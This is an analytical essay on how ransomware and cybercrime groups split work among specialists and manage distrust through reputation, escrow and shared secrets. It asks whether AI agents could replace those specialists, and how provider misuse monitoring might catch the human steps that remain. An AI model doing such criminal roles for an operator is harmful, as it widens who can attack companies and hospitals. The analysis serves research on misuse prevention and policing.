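# AI agents and the coordination problems of criminal groups

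## Who does what in a cybercrime operation

Cybercrime is crime in which digital technology plays a significant part. Profit-driven cybercrime ranges from running fake online auctions, which takes little technical ability, to hacking into large companies and demanding millions of dollars. In *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), Jonathan Lusthaus draws on interviews with almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former offenders to describe a specialised industry of coders, managers and street criminals. Most of these people do one kind of work and depend on others for the rest. They cannot take disputes to court, and they often know their partners only by a nickname.

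AI agents, which are AI models that can complete long tasks with little help, might take over some of these roles. A criminal with a capable agent would have fewer partners to find, vet and pay. That could let many more people mount serious attacks, depending on how criminals divide the work now and what makes that division hard to maintain.

### The roles in a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, and some now skip the encryption. An attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 cut staff off from appointment data, and some surgeons looked for patients who had already had their operations. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency,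 divides such an attack into separate functions. A different person can perform each function and sell the result to the next, though one person may perform several.

The malware developer writes the ransomware and keeps it working. US prosecutors allege that Rostislav Panev did this for LockBit, a group that attacked more than 2,500 victims and took at least $500 million in ransoms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States* (2025), LockBit's chief administrator paid Panev about $10,000 a month from June 2022 to February 2024. A developer can leak the code or sell it to a rival. Code for LockBit and Conti, another large group, has leaked, and any criminal can now use it. An arrested developer can do even more damage. Investigators found passwords on Panev's computer for LockBit's code repository and the control panel its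 attackers used, and Panev admitted to Israeli authorities that he had done coding work for the group.

Attackers also need a way into a victim's network, which often comes from a specialist called an initial access broker. Brokers gather large numbers of possible ways in, test which ones lead to a real company, estimate what the company is worth and resell the best, typically for thousands of dollars. In March 2026 a court in Indiana sentenced a broker, Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg, to 81 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026) links him to dozens of ransomware attacks and states that he took a share when victims paid. A dishonest broker could sell access that no longer works, or sell the same access to two buyers who then interfere with each other.

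The affiliate carries out the attack with the group's tools in return for a share of the ransom. Two American cybersecurity professionals, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, did this in 2023 with a third man, Angelo Martino. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026), they agreed to pay 20% of any ransom to the administrators of BlackCat, the group whose ransomware they used, and keep 80% for themselves. One victim paid about $1.2 million.

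Affiliates see much of a group's operation from inside and can leak what they see. In August 2021 a disgruntled Conti affiliate posted the group's training materials on a criminal forum (Gray, Cable and colleagues, *Money Over Morals*, 2023). Affiliates can also cause trouble for the group by their choice of victim. LockBit denied responsibility for an attack on Britain's Royal Mail until it had worked out which of its affiliates had carried it out.

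Affiliates have as much to fear from the group as it has from them. In March 2024 an affiliate called Notchy complained on a forum that BlackCat had kept all of a $22 million ransom, apparently paid by the US company Change Healthcare. Krebs on Security (2024), a news site on cybercrime, reported that BlackCat's operators blamed the police and closed down, while outside researchers thought they had run off with the money. Notchy claimed to still have the stolen data, so the victim had apparently paid without getting what it was promised.

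Sometimes the affiliate negotiates with the victim, and sometimes a specialist does. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who worked for the extortion group Karakurt, searched stolen data for material that would frighten the victim and conducted or advised on the talks, but did not carry out the break-ins. The US Department of Justice's *Global ransomware group negotiator involved in $56 million cyberattacks sentenced* (2026) puts his pay at 10% of the ransoms he negotiated. A negotiator can betray their own side by revealing its bargaining position, and the best-documented case took place on the victims' side. Martino, the third man in the BlackCat case, worked as a negotiator for companies under attack. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026) describes how he sold his clients' confidential positions to BlackCat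 so that it could hold out for larger ransoms. A gang's own negotiator could similarly sell the gang's position to the victim, or settle low in return for a private payment.

Cybercrime operations need servers. Suppliers of "bulletproof" hosting rent them out and claim that the police will not be able to shut them down. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) calls such hosting a key component of cybercrime. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that one Russian supplier, Media Land, allegedly served groups including LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. A host can cut off a customer mid-attack, and it may also hold records useful to investigators.

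The ransom arrives in cryptocurrency, and somebody has to convert it into spendable money, a step known as cash-out. Some groups use specialist launderers or complicit exchanges. In other kinds of cybercrime, the job often falls to money mules, people whose accounts or identities are used to receive criminal money and pass it on. Anyone in this role can keep the money, and also knows something about where it went. Conti's members were surprisingly careless about who could learn where their money went. Gray and colleagues traced millions of dollars from wallets in the group's leaked messages to Gemini and Binance, two exchanges that check their customers' identities.

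Managers coordinate everyone else, which can take a lot of work, as the internal chats of the group Conti show. A Ukrainian researcher leaked the chats in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the main set contains more than 168,000 messages. In one message, a manager called "mango" describes to the group's leader, "stern", a team of 81 people, including one who had yet to start, with a monthly wage bill of $146,294. The five best-connected people in the chats were all managers. They hired staff, followed up on work, paid salaries and approved expenses. Conti recruited through ordinary job sites, and when workers asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency and what their employer was called, managers gave false or evasive answers.

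The manager can also betray the group, by taking the payroll. The NCSC and National Crime Agency report that Conti's boss appears to have left in early 2022 with most of the money for wages. A wallet linked to him held about $95 million at the time. Those who stayed could not pay the staff, and the group temporarily disbanded.

### How offenders organise the work

Some offenders work alone or nearly alone. *The Group Element of Cybercrime* (Nurse and Bada, 2019) describes the head of the Carbanak gang, which broke into banking systems, as skilled enough to find software flaws and write malware himself. Even he worked with three others, who did not know one another and talked only online. At the bottom of the ransomware trade, small groups buy and use a finished program. One seller listed the source code of a ransomware family called Dharma for as little as $2,000. The NCSC and National Crime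 Agency observe that these groups tend to be less skilled and often lack the connections for more profitable arrangements.

The groups at the other end are firms with staff. EvilCorp, a Russian group, had offices, salaries, holidays and sick pay. Conti was also largely a firm, though accounts of its pay differ. The NCSC and National Crime Agency describe attackers who earned a salary plus commission, while most of the profit went to the core group. Gray and colleagues examined 32 Conti ransom addresses and found that money from 17 of them went straight to two wallets in fixed proportions, with the group most often receiving only 20%. Conti probably used salaried attackers and outside affiliates at the same time.

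Criminal forums are markets, an arrangement between working alone and working in a firm. Strangers use them to advertise, buy and complain, and the larger ones have thousands of members. Lusthaus compares them to eBay in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* Buyers leave ratings and reviews. For a large deal, a third party can hold the payment until the goods have been checked, and a senior member can rule on a dispute and ban the losing party. These are forms of extra-legal governance, meaning rules and penalties that criminals enforce themselves because no court will help them.

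Such markets make crime-as-a-service possible: a specialist sells or rents out one part of a crime, such as access to a hacked network. Lusthaus thinks the name makes an ordinary division of labour sound newer than it is. Ransomware-as-a-service is the best-known case. A ransomware group supplies the program, a web portal for talking to victims and a site for publishing stolen data, while affiliates find the victims and attack them. The group's cut was once about 45%, but it fell as more groups competed for affiliates. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware economy, notes that affiliates move freely between groups in search of better terms. Groups also look for affiliates. *Inside LockBit* (2025), an analysis of a leaked LockBit database, describes a cheap $777 entry programme that the group used to scout for recruits.

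### AI agents and misuse monitoring

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. For example, a chatbot might explain how to organise a set of files, while an agent would open and sort them, and try something else if some would not open. The human who sets the goal and supervises the agent is the operator. In substitution, the operator gives an agent work for which a criminal would otherwise need another person. A human still plans the crime, and the agent fills one or more of the jobs. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a different possibility, in which the agent plans the crime itself and hires people for the parts that need them.

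Misuse monitoring is the work an AI provider does to detect, investigate and report harmful use of its models. Providers can do this because most users reach a model through the provider's computers, where their requests leave a record. Monitoring is separate from guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse a harmful request or fail to complete it, so a provider can monitor harmful use that its guardrails let through. Providers cannot see what people do with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on a private machine.

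### Skill and coordination

AI could help a criminal in two ways that are easy to confuse. It could lower the skill barrier, which is the knowledge a person needs to do a task alone. It could also ease a coordination bottleneck, which is a step in joint work (finding, vetting, managing or paying partners) whose difficulty limits what the whole group can do.

Suppose an affiliate wants to stop renting ransomware and start a group. With a tool that teaches coding, the affiliate writes better code after some months of study and is perhaps harder to fool about other people's code. But somebody still has to maintain the program while the affiliate is busy attacking companies. So the affiliate still has to find a coder, decide whether to believe what the coder says, and hand over source code that the coder could leak. The affiliate can avoid looking for a coder only if a tool writes and maintains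 the program on instruction.

Problems of skill and problems of coordination are not completely separate, since a person who had learned every trade and had unlimited time would need no partners. But few offenders are good at every part of the business, and Lusthaus argues that they do better to invest in one trade and rely on others for the rest. With crime-as-a-service, a buyer of ransomware needs much less technical knowledge than its author but has to rely on a supplier who may cheat.

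### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting AI agents to widen access to serious cybercrime runs as follows.

1. **Sophisticated operations need several specialists.** A ransomware attack takes code, access, an attacker, a negotiator, servers and a way to launder the proceeds, and one person can seldom supply them all.
2. **The difficulty of finding trustworthy specialists limits how many groups form and how large they grow.** Trustworthiness here means how likely a partner is to do what was agreed. Lusthaus cites the economist Douglass North, who held that people cooperate readily when they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record. Cooperation is hard to sustain among many players who lack that information. According to this step, some would-be organisers never assemble a team, and others keep theirs small.
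3. **AI agents can do the specialists' work.** An agent need not match the best human in the trade. It has to do the job well enough for the operation to succeed.
4. **Using agents removes the need for trust and does not merely move it.** The operator does not have to rely on somebody else in the specialist's place, such as a seller of criminal AI tools, or on the agent itself in ways that are just as risky.

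If all four hold, more people could mount sophisticated operations than can today.

5. **The human needs that remain can be observed and used against them.** Whatever agents cannot do, operators must still get from other people, and AI providers, banks or police may be able to detect the attempt or make it fail.

The conclusion depends on all of the first four steps. For instance, if good partners were easy to find, agents would save existing groups some wages but would not create many new ones. Step 5 can hold even where steps 3 and 4 fail, because an operator still has to find more human partners when agents can do less.

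## Why criminal partners are hard to trust

An affiliate who hires a coder has to rely on a professional criminal, and no court will help if the coder cheats. A premise of the argument about AI agents is that this difficulty keeps criminal groups few and small. That premise is easier to judge if we distinguish between trustworthiness, trust, enforcement and cooperation, which people often confuse.

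A coder's trustworthiness is how likely the coder is to keep an agreement, and an affiliate's trust is reliance on that trustworthiness. *Trust among Cybercriminals?* (Yip, Webber and Shadbolt, 2013) uses the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as a subjective probability. It is one person's estimate of how likely another is to act in a certain way, when the action affects the first person and they cannot check it beforehand. The estimate can be wrong, so an affiliate may trust a swindler or turn away a coder who would have kept the agreement. Cooperation is the partners' joint work, and enforcement is any penalty for breaking their agreement, such as a fine, a beating or the loss of future business.

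People can cooperate with very little trust. Yip and colleagues point out that criminals who distrust each other can still count the money and test the goods before either side leaves. So working together does not prove that criminals trust each other, and they can continue when trust falls if they have another way to deter cheating.

### Search, vetting and enforcement

Besides paying a partner, a criminal has to handle search, vetting and enforcement. Search means finding somebody who might do the job. Vetting means working out whether that person is competent, honest and not working for the police. Enforcement includes watching the partner, punishing cheating and absorbing the losses when neither works.

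Needing a partner who is both skilled and honest multiplies the number of candidates a criminal has to vet. Suppose half the coders on a forum are good enough, a fifth would keep a bargain, and skill and honesty are unrelated. Then one coder in ten is suitable, and an affiliate who can vet perfectly still has to vet ten on average to find one. Searching only among friends makes vetting easier but leaves few people to choose from, and searching more widely brings in more cheats and undercover police officers along with the extra candidates.

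### Hidden information and hidden action

Vetting is hard because of hidden information. Before a deal, one side does not know whether the other is competent, a cheat or an informant. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this can ruin a market. Suppose half the sellers of stolen data have files worth $100 and half have junk, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A careful buyer will pay no more than $50. If sellers of good data will not accept less than $60, they leave, and only junk remains. According to Yip and colleagues, the researchers Herley and Florêncio applied this reasoning to open chat channels, where sellers charged 50 cents for access to bank accounts supposedly holding more than $2,000. Herley and Florêncio concluded that most of what people traded there was worth very little, and that serious business took place in closed groups.

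A buyer in a criminal market can lose money on a bad product, but can also go to prison if a partner is an informant. Yip and colleagues studied conversations from forums for trading stolen card data, in collaboration with Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. In one, a member passed on a warning from a friend, who said that police had come to his workplace and asked him to help with a sting on the forum. The member advised everyone against forming new relationships. Readers could not easily check the warning, but it gave them a reason to turn away newcomers, including competent ones who would have kept their word.

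Criminals also face the problem of hidden action, which means they cannot see or punish what a partner does once the work is under way. A launderer might tell a ransomware group that an exchange has frozen the group's money, and the group cannot easily find out whether the launderer has stolen it. A coder can deliver excellent ransomware and then sell a copy to a rival. Better vetting does not solve this, because a partner who was sincere at the start may later get a better offer or come under police pressure. Notchy, the affiliate who accused BlackCat of keeping a whole ransom, could complain on a forum but could not make the group pay.

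Lusthaus (2012) argues in *Trust in the World of Cybercrime* that anonymity makes it harder for criminals to judge a partner beforehand and to retaliate if the partner cheats. Text on a screen carries fewer social cues than a conversation in person, and an offender cannot easily threaten somebody whose name and country they do not know. A cheat can also drop one nickname and come back under another.

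But anonymity also protects offenders, because a partner who never learned an affiliate's name cannot give it to the police. Anonymity therefore makes partners more likely to cheat but limits the damage they can do by informing on each other. Which effect matters more depends on the job. A group about to hand over its source code has much more reason to want its partner's name than the buyer of a $50 file has to want the seller's.

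### When cooperation keeps itself going

In *Institutions*, Douglass North (1991) argues that people cooperate easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past conduct and are few in number. He illustrates this with the history of trade. Villagers could exchange goods easily because they knew each other well and the threat of violence kept order. Once merchants sent cargoes abroad, they could no longer see how their agents behaved, and many sent relatives. Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean shared information within their community and together shut out agents who cheated.

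North argues that as trade becomes more complex and impersonal, personal ties and ostracism are no longer enough, and people need effective enforcement of contracts between strangers, which criminals cannot get from a state. But he also describes merchants who managed long-distance trade with partly voluntary enforcement, including their own courts. His theory therefore implies that the size of criminal groups depends on how well criminals can enforce agreements without state courts, so crime need not stay small.

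A standard model from game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows how much repetition can do by itself. Suppose a coder and an affiliate do one job after another, and in each job each of them either keeps the agreement or cheats. Four quantities matter:

- T, the temptation, is what a cheat earns from a job when the other partner is loyal.
- R, the reward, is what each earns when both are loyal.
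- P, the punishment, is what each earns per job when both cheat, and also what each earns per round once they have stopped working together.
- d is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A loyal partner whom the other cheats earns even less than P. In a single job, cheating pays better whatever the other person does, so neither should trust the other. Now suppose both stay loyal until one cheats, and that a single betrayal ends the relationship for good. Staying loyal is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). Cheating now is worth T at once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1−d). Loyalty pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

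d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 10, R = 4 and P = 0, cooperation requires d to be at least 6/10, or 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a lifetime of loyalty is worth 4/0.4 = 10, the same as one betrayal. These numbers are only illustrative, but a larger payout from betrayal raises the d that cooperation requires. If T rises to 100 while R stays at 4, d has to be at least 0.96. A group that takes one very large ransom may therefore do better to keep it and close down, even if it had treated its affiliates well for years.

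Criminals also can't be sure there will be a next round. Suppose there is a 50% chance after each job that the partner vanishes or goes to prison, leaving the other with nothing more from the relationship. The next round's payoff then counts for at most half as much as this one's, so d cannot exceed 0.5 even for somebody with unlimited patience. Loyalty is now worth at most 4/0.5 = 8, while betrayal is worth 10. Each partner therefore does better by cheating at the first opportunity, though both would earn more if they could commit to staying loyal. With these payoffs, a perfectly patient partner can tolerate a risk of up to 40% per round, and somebody who values the next round at 90% of this one can tolerate only about 33%.

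Criminal partners act on the risk they perceive. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the RCMP, Canada's national police force, Paolo Campana, a sociologist who has studied mafia wiretaps, suggests that police use this by sometimes seizing drugs without announcing it, so that traffickers suspect each other of stealing them.

### Signals and hostages

Since repetition often fails, criminals look for other ways to tell good partners from bad ones and to bind the partners they have. In *Codes of the Underworld*, Gambetta uses signalling theory to explain the first problem. Because anybody can claim to be a reliable criminal, the claim becomes believable when it comes with behaviour that a genuine criminal can carry out and most impostors cannot. Committing a serious crime in front of a recruiter is one such signal, because an undercover officer will usually have to refuse.

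The recruiter also now has something to use against the recruit later. The economist Thomas Schelling described this idea in 1960 with the example of a kidnapper who would like to release a victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a disgraceful act, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The secret would then work like a hostage, because the kidnapper could reveal it if the victim went to the police.

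Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, tested this on 186 students at the University of Bologna. Two players each decided whether to join a venture, and if either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both joined, a coin toss decided which of them controlled the money. That player could share it, so that each got €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a €1 loss. A selfish player who expected the other to be selfish too would stay out, since an even chance of winning €8.50 or losing €1 is worth only €3.75 on average.

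After eight rounds, the 94 students who had chosen to run off with the money at least three times were labeled "hawks" and the rest "doves". In later rounds, players in some groups could pay 50 cents to fine a partner €4 if that partner had been revealed as a hawk. Without this option, hawks mostly cheated each other. With it, two hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as much as two doves did.

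But few hawks revealed themselves, and fewer did so with the fine than without it. Those who did may have been unusually shrewd, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work among people who understand it, but not how often strangers would discover it. Experienced criminals might do better than students because they need partners badly and have more practice at keeping each other's secrets.

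In the model of repeated jobs, a hostage makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose a betrayed partner can reveal something that lowers the cheat's payoff by 3. The temptation falls from 10 to 7, and the threshold for cooperation falls from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43. A patient pair can now cooperate despite a 50% chance each round that one of them disappears. If the revelation lowers the cheat's payoff by 6 or more, even a single job is safe, provided the victim really would carry out the threat.

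An offender's face can serve as the same kind of hostage. An offender who has spent years behind a nickname and then meets a partner in person gives that partner a way to identify them. Lusthaus (2018), in *Honour Among (Cyber)thieves?*, drew on interviews with former cybercriminals and found that offline meetings may help them cooperate, and this exposure may be part of the reason.

Gambetta and Przepiorka list several weaknesses in arrangements where criminals hold incriminating secrets about each other. Nobody wants to be the first to confess to a partner. A partner who promises to destroy the evidence may have kept a copy. One who is arrested may trade the secret to the police for leniency. The threat of exposure also works only if the police will act on a tip, so a hacker whose own government ignores attacks on foreigners gives a partner little leverage by admitting to such an attack.

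### Kinship and shared violence

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, looked for hostages of this kind in two mafia groups, a Camorra clan based near Naples and a Russian group that had moved to Rome. They used police transcripts of telephone calls within each group, which covered about 1,400 contacts among 51 people in the Camorra clan and 295 among 22 in the Russian group. They tested whether being related, or having shared information about violent acts, predicted how often two members were in contact.

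One interpretation is that shared knowledge of violent crimes and family ties both serve as hostages against betrayal. Two members who have discussed a murder can each expose the other. If a member has relatives in the group, the group knows whom to target in revenge. During a Sicilian mafia war in the early 1980s, killers murdered eight relatives of Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso who later testified for the state, though none of the eight had a role in the mafia.

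Kinship and shared knowledge of violence both went with more frequent contact. Shared knowledge of violence had the stronger effect, even in the family-based Camorra clan. The clan's boss seems to have understood this. Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) quotes Campana and Varese's account of a murder for which he instructed every man in the squad to fire at least one shot, so that each became a hostage to the rest.

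The shared secrets could be a result of close cooperation, since important members may talk to everybody about everything, including violence. Campana and Varese partly address this objection. According to Campana, the pattern extended to tasks for which violence was unnecessary or even harmful, such as moving money into new territories. That makes it less likely that members were in touch only because they were planning violence together. But some members may still have heard more secrets because others already trusted them.

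Newer evidence supports the claim about kinship. *The dynamics of criminal collaboration* (Calderoni, Lerner and Bright, 2025) analyses meetings and phone calls from three large investigations into the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. Relatives, members of the same clan and people who had worked together before were more likely to take part in the same meetings and calls. Family, clan and leadership mattered more for meetings than for calls, which fits the idea that people rely on older ties when more is at stake.

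Few cybercriminals can threaten a partner's family, but some choose partners they already know. Oxford University Press' *Cybercrime as a local phenomenon* (2017) describes online fraud in Romania, much of it centred on towns such as Râmnicu Vâlcea, where offenders often work with people from the same school or neighbourhood. They sell goods that do not exist, which can earn millions of dollars a year and takes so little technical skill that they can find capable partners locally. An organiser who needs a first-rate malware developer may not know one, and then has to either trust a stranger or settle for a less skilled friend.

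### Reputation and escrow

Forums let strangers deal with each other by making past conduct visible. If other members hear about the cheating, a cheat can lose every future customer, not just one partner as in the model of repeated jobs. Members therefore still have a reason to behave well even if one partner is arrested. This works only if other members believe the complaint and the cheat values the nickname enough not to abandon it.

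Newcomers have a harder time, because many members refuse to deal with anyone who has no reputation, and a newcomer cannot earn one without deals. Yip and colleagues describe how a seller can get around this by giving samples to a senior member, who tests them and publishes a review. The seller then becomes a "Reviewed Vendor". For occasional deals, traders can use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment. Escrow officers on the forums that Yip and colleagues studied usually charged 5–10%, which gives a rough idea of what traders would pay to avoid relying on each other.

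Both arrangements depend on the people who run them. Both sides of a deal have to trust the escrow officer, who sometimes holds enough money to be tempted to run off with it. On the open chat channels, even administrators could be cheats. Police can also close the forum. When they shut down ShadowCrew in 2004, its members lost the place where others knew their nicknames and could look up their past behavior.

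Escrow suits goods that a buyer can test immediately, such as stolen card numbers. It helps protect buyers from sellers who hide poor quality, but does much less to protect people from partners who secretly cheat them after the deal. An escrow officer can confirm that ransomware works today, but cannot hold the payment for years in case the coder leaks the software. Criminal markets should therefore work better for products and short jobs than for long partnerships in which each side learns the other's secrets.

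### Why each extra partner adds risk

North's third condition was small numbers. Suppose an operation fails if any one partner betrays it, and that each of n partners stays loyal with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay loyal is:

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If eight partners are each independently 95% likely to stay loyal, the chance that all of them do is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Even an organiser who chose every partner well would therefore face about a one-in-three chance of betrayal by at least one of them. The chance that all stay loyal rises to about 0.86 with three such partners, and falls to about 0.17 with eight partners who are each 80% likely to stay loyal.

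Like the earlier numbers, these are illustrative. They also rely on the assumption that partners decide independently. In practice, one arrest may lead several partners to inform at once, and relatives may all stay loyal or all inform. But even without independence, if each of eight partners has a 5% chance of betraying the group, the chance that all stay loyal must be between 60% and 95%. It is 95% if they would all betray the group in the same circumstances, and 60% if no two would ever do so in the same circumstances.

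It matters more whether one betrayal would ruin the whole operation. Conti planned for a team of 81. If each member is 95% likely to stay loyal, the formula gives a team that size less than a 2% chance of avoiding betrayal, yet Conti operated on that scale and collected large ransoms. Most of its workers probably could not have destroyed the group by themselves, and its managers hid the employer's identity from some of them. So n should count only the people who could wreck the operation, and in a well-run group they may be far fewer than the people on the payroll.

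The formula also helps estimate when another partner is worth adding. If one betrayal would lose the group everything, a partner who is 95% likely to stay loyal has to raise the takings by more than about 5%, before that person's pay, and one who is 80% likely to stay loyal has to raise them by more than 25%. A good malware developer or launderer could easily raise them by more than 25%. Distrust would therefore mostly discourage groups from adding partners who contribute only a little. It would stop an organiser from hiring an essential specialist only if candidates were very unreliable or very hard to find.

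## How far distrust has limited cybercrime groups

How far distrust limits criminals depends on how often their partners cheat them and how well they cope when it happens. Cybercriminals have built an industry, even though in theory people who cannot sue each other, and often cannot find each other, should work alone or in very small groups. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus calls this a paradox and tries to explain it with fieldwork.

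Lusthaus's fieldwork took seven years and covered 20 countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Romania, China, Nigeria and Brazil. He also used legal documents, mostly American, and the archives of criminal forums. Of the almost 250 people he interviewed, 97 were security professionals, 72 worked in law enforcement and 20 were former cybercriminals. Some offenders wrote to him from prison over weeks or months.

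This sample misses people who wanted to start a criminal group but never found a coder they trusted, which matters for the argument about AI agents. They had no victims to prompt a police investigation and no criminal career to describe in an interview. So the interviews are better evidence of how active offenders coped with distrust than of how many people it stopped. The interviews are also fairly old, as those with a stated year took place between 2011 and 2018, before Conti or BlackCat existed.

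The former offenders, whom Lusthaus gives false names, chose their partners with some care. "Scott", a North American, first asked people he already worked with to recommend a supplier. He used forums as "a sort of last resort" because of the number of cheats, whom criminals call rippers. Once he found somebody reliable, he kept going back to them. "Jonas", who wrote malware, remembered customers being much more aggressive when he was new. After he had built a track record, he could take longer over their requests.

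### The rise of forums and the retreat from them

The history of profit-driven cybercrime is something like a natural experiment, because offenders' ability to check on each other improved sharply and later got worse. In the 1990s, according to Lusthaus, most offenders worked alone. Those who traded met on chat channels that kept no record of conversations, so a buyer could not look up how a seller had treated earlier customers.

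Around 2000, forums, which store members' posts, began to replace chat as cybercriminals' main meeting place. CarderPlanet, one of the first forums for trading stolen card data, opened in 2001, and ShadowCrew followed in 2002. Yip and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that ShadowCrew's members trafficked at least 1.7 million card numbers. Lusthaus describes these years as a golden age of sorts, when offenders from around the world traded with and learned from each other. Some of them later formed lasting groups.

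The US Secret Service then ran an informant inside ShadowCrew, and one operation in 2004 ended both sites. Two successors, CardersMarket and DarkMarket, appeared in 2005 and 2006 and feuded bitterly.

DarkMarket's vetting failed to keep out Keith Mularski, an FBI agent who used the name Master Splyntr and became one of the site's administrators. According to iTnews' *FBI administrated over busted online crime site*, his job there was to let in criminals who stole from the public and keep out those who stole from other criminals, so members were relying on the FBI to protect them from cheats. The head of CardersMarket, who called himself Iceman, worked out who Mularski was, but Computerworld New Zealand reports that DarkMarket's other administrators let Mularski stay for another two years. They had some reason to doubt a warning from a rival. The operation ended in October 2008, and the FBI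 (2008) counted 56 arrests and $70 million in prevented losses.

Lusthaus found that once the story came out, many of the more experienced offenders moved from large, open marketplaces to small, close-knit networks, where they could vet people themselves. Small-scale cooperation continued, but cooperation among large numbers of strangers suffered.

This sequence fits the claim that distrust limits cooperation, but other things changed at the same time. More businesses were putting their data and payments online around 2000, which would have attracted thieves even without forums. The arrests in 2004 and 2008 frightened the people who remained, but they also removed capable organisers. The evidence for the retreat is mainly testimony, and Lusthaus does not estimate how many people left the big forums or how much less they stole as a result.

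Comparing forums and chat channels in the same years avoids the first of these problems, because the spread of online shopping cannot explain a difference between them. Chat channels survived the arrival of forums, and Yip and colleagues cite studies published in 2006 and 2007 that found the channels full of cheats. So while DarkMarket was open, criminals were trading similar goods in both kinds of place, and the serious trade went to the forums, which had records and rules. Self-selection may still explain part of the difference, since the more capable criminals could have preferred forums for other reasons.

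Yip and colleagues treat uncertainty about a partner as a transaction cost, meaning a cost of arranging a deal on top of the price of the goods. They argue that this cost was too high on chat channels for the market to grow. Forums lowered it through a hierarchy in which administrators appointed people they trusted to check the sellers, so a newcomer could rely on the people at the top without knowing everyone below them. The forums needed both a network, in which members traded as they liked, and a hierarchy to police the trade. In 2002 the legal scholar Susan Brenner had predicted that online criminals would organise in networks without hierarchies.

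One conversation that Yip and colleagues reproduce shows distrust limiting a forum's size. An administrator had closed registration after a Russian magazine's special issue on card fraud brought a flood of teenagers to the site. He said he hoped to keep it closed permanently so that rippers the forum had expelled could not return under new names. Another member objected that the forum would then get no new sellers or ideas. The administrator compromised by letting experienced people apply by email.

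### The disputes on Darkode

Darkode was an English-language forum for malware and hacking tools that ran from 2007 or 2008 until police closed it in 2015. A US prosecutor called it the most sophisticated English-speaking forum for criminal hackers in the world. Newcomers normally needed a sponsor and had to introduce themselves to the other members. Members could reject them, but about 95% of applications with a known outcome succeeded, perhaps because the forum's four administrators had issued 38% of the invitations.

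In April 2013 a French hacker called Xylitol published thousands of screenshots of the forum's discussions, going back to early 2009. *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks* (Dupont and Lusthaus, 2021) used these screenshots to study the section where members accused each other of cheating. Two assistants read and coded every thread by hand and found 160 disputes.

The complaints came from 99 people and named 117, which is a lot for a forum with only a few hundred members. From these figures and the 348 profiles in the database, Dupont and Lusthaus estimate that about 28% of members made a complaint and 22% faced one. One member remarked that "everyone can scam everyone," however tight the rules on invitations.

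At least 58% of the complaints were about sellers and only 7.5% about buyers. Many sellers demanded payment in advance, which protected them but put their customers at risk. The most common complaint, in 35 cases, was that a seller took the money and delivered nothing. More than 83% of accusations were against guests or people whose status Dupont and Lusthaus could not establish, and less than 3% were against administrators or members of the highest ordinary rank. Senior members had more reputation to lose, so they may well have cheated less. Junior members may also have been afraid to accuse them.

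The sums were small. Complainants gave a figure in 74 of the disputes, with a median loss of $300, a mean of $1,175 and a maximum of $18,000. Punishment was uncommon:

| Outcome | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| Ban | 12.5% |
| Repayment or other compensation | 9.4% |
| Suspension | 1.2% |
| No clear outcome | 76.9% |

The last row probably includes some people the forum thought innocent, because administrators did not announce acquittals. Others may have lost business just because somebody named them in public. But a victim on Darkode could not count on getting any money back.

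Multiplying the mean loss by the 74 disputes gives a total of about $87,000 over roughly four years. One member, the Russian malware seller Paunch, reportedly took in $50,000 a month from Darkode and other forums. All the losses with a stated amount therefore add up to less than two months of his reported revenue, which makes cheating look like a tolerable expense.

The complaints cover only deals that people went through with. If members were afraid of strangers, they would risk only small amounts on them, so any losses they complained about would also be small. A median loss of $300 therefore fits high distrust as well as it fits the idea that cheating hardly mattered. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which larger deals members had considered and dropped.

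The data also cannot show how often people cheated, because nobody knows how many deals they made. The 160 disputes would be 16% of 1,000 deals but 0.16% of 100,000. The leak also did not include private messages, so any complaints members made privately to an administrator are missing.

Some remarks in the threads suggest that the risk varied a lot with the type of work. One administrator warned that anybody who handed bank accounts to random people should expect to be cheated 90% of the time. Another member agreed that 90% of people in the cash-out business were scammers, and a third wanted the forum to stick to malware. These were offhand, annoyed comments, and nobody had measured the rate. But if they are roughly right, an organiser looking for a stranger to handle money would go through about ten candidates to find an honest one, and could lose money to each of the other nine. Buying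 malware from a stranger might be much less risky.

### Four layers, from open forums to offline groups

Lusthaus divides the criminal underground into four layers. The most visible is open forums and marketplaces, and the second is closed forums such as Darkode, which vet their members. Both can have hundreds or thousands of users. The third is private groups that talk through chat services and may have a few dozen members. The core is made up of offenders who work together in person, sometimes in firms of fewer than ten people.

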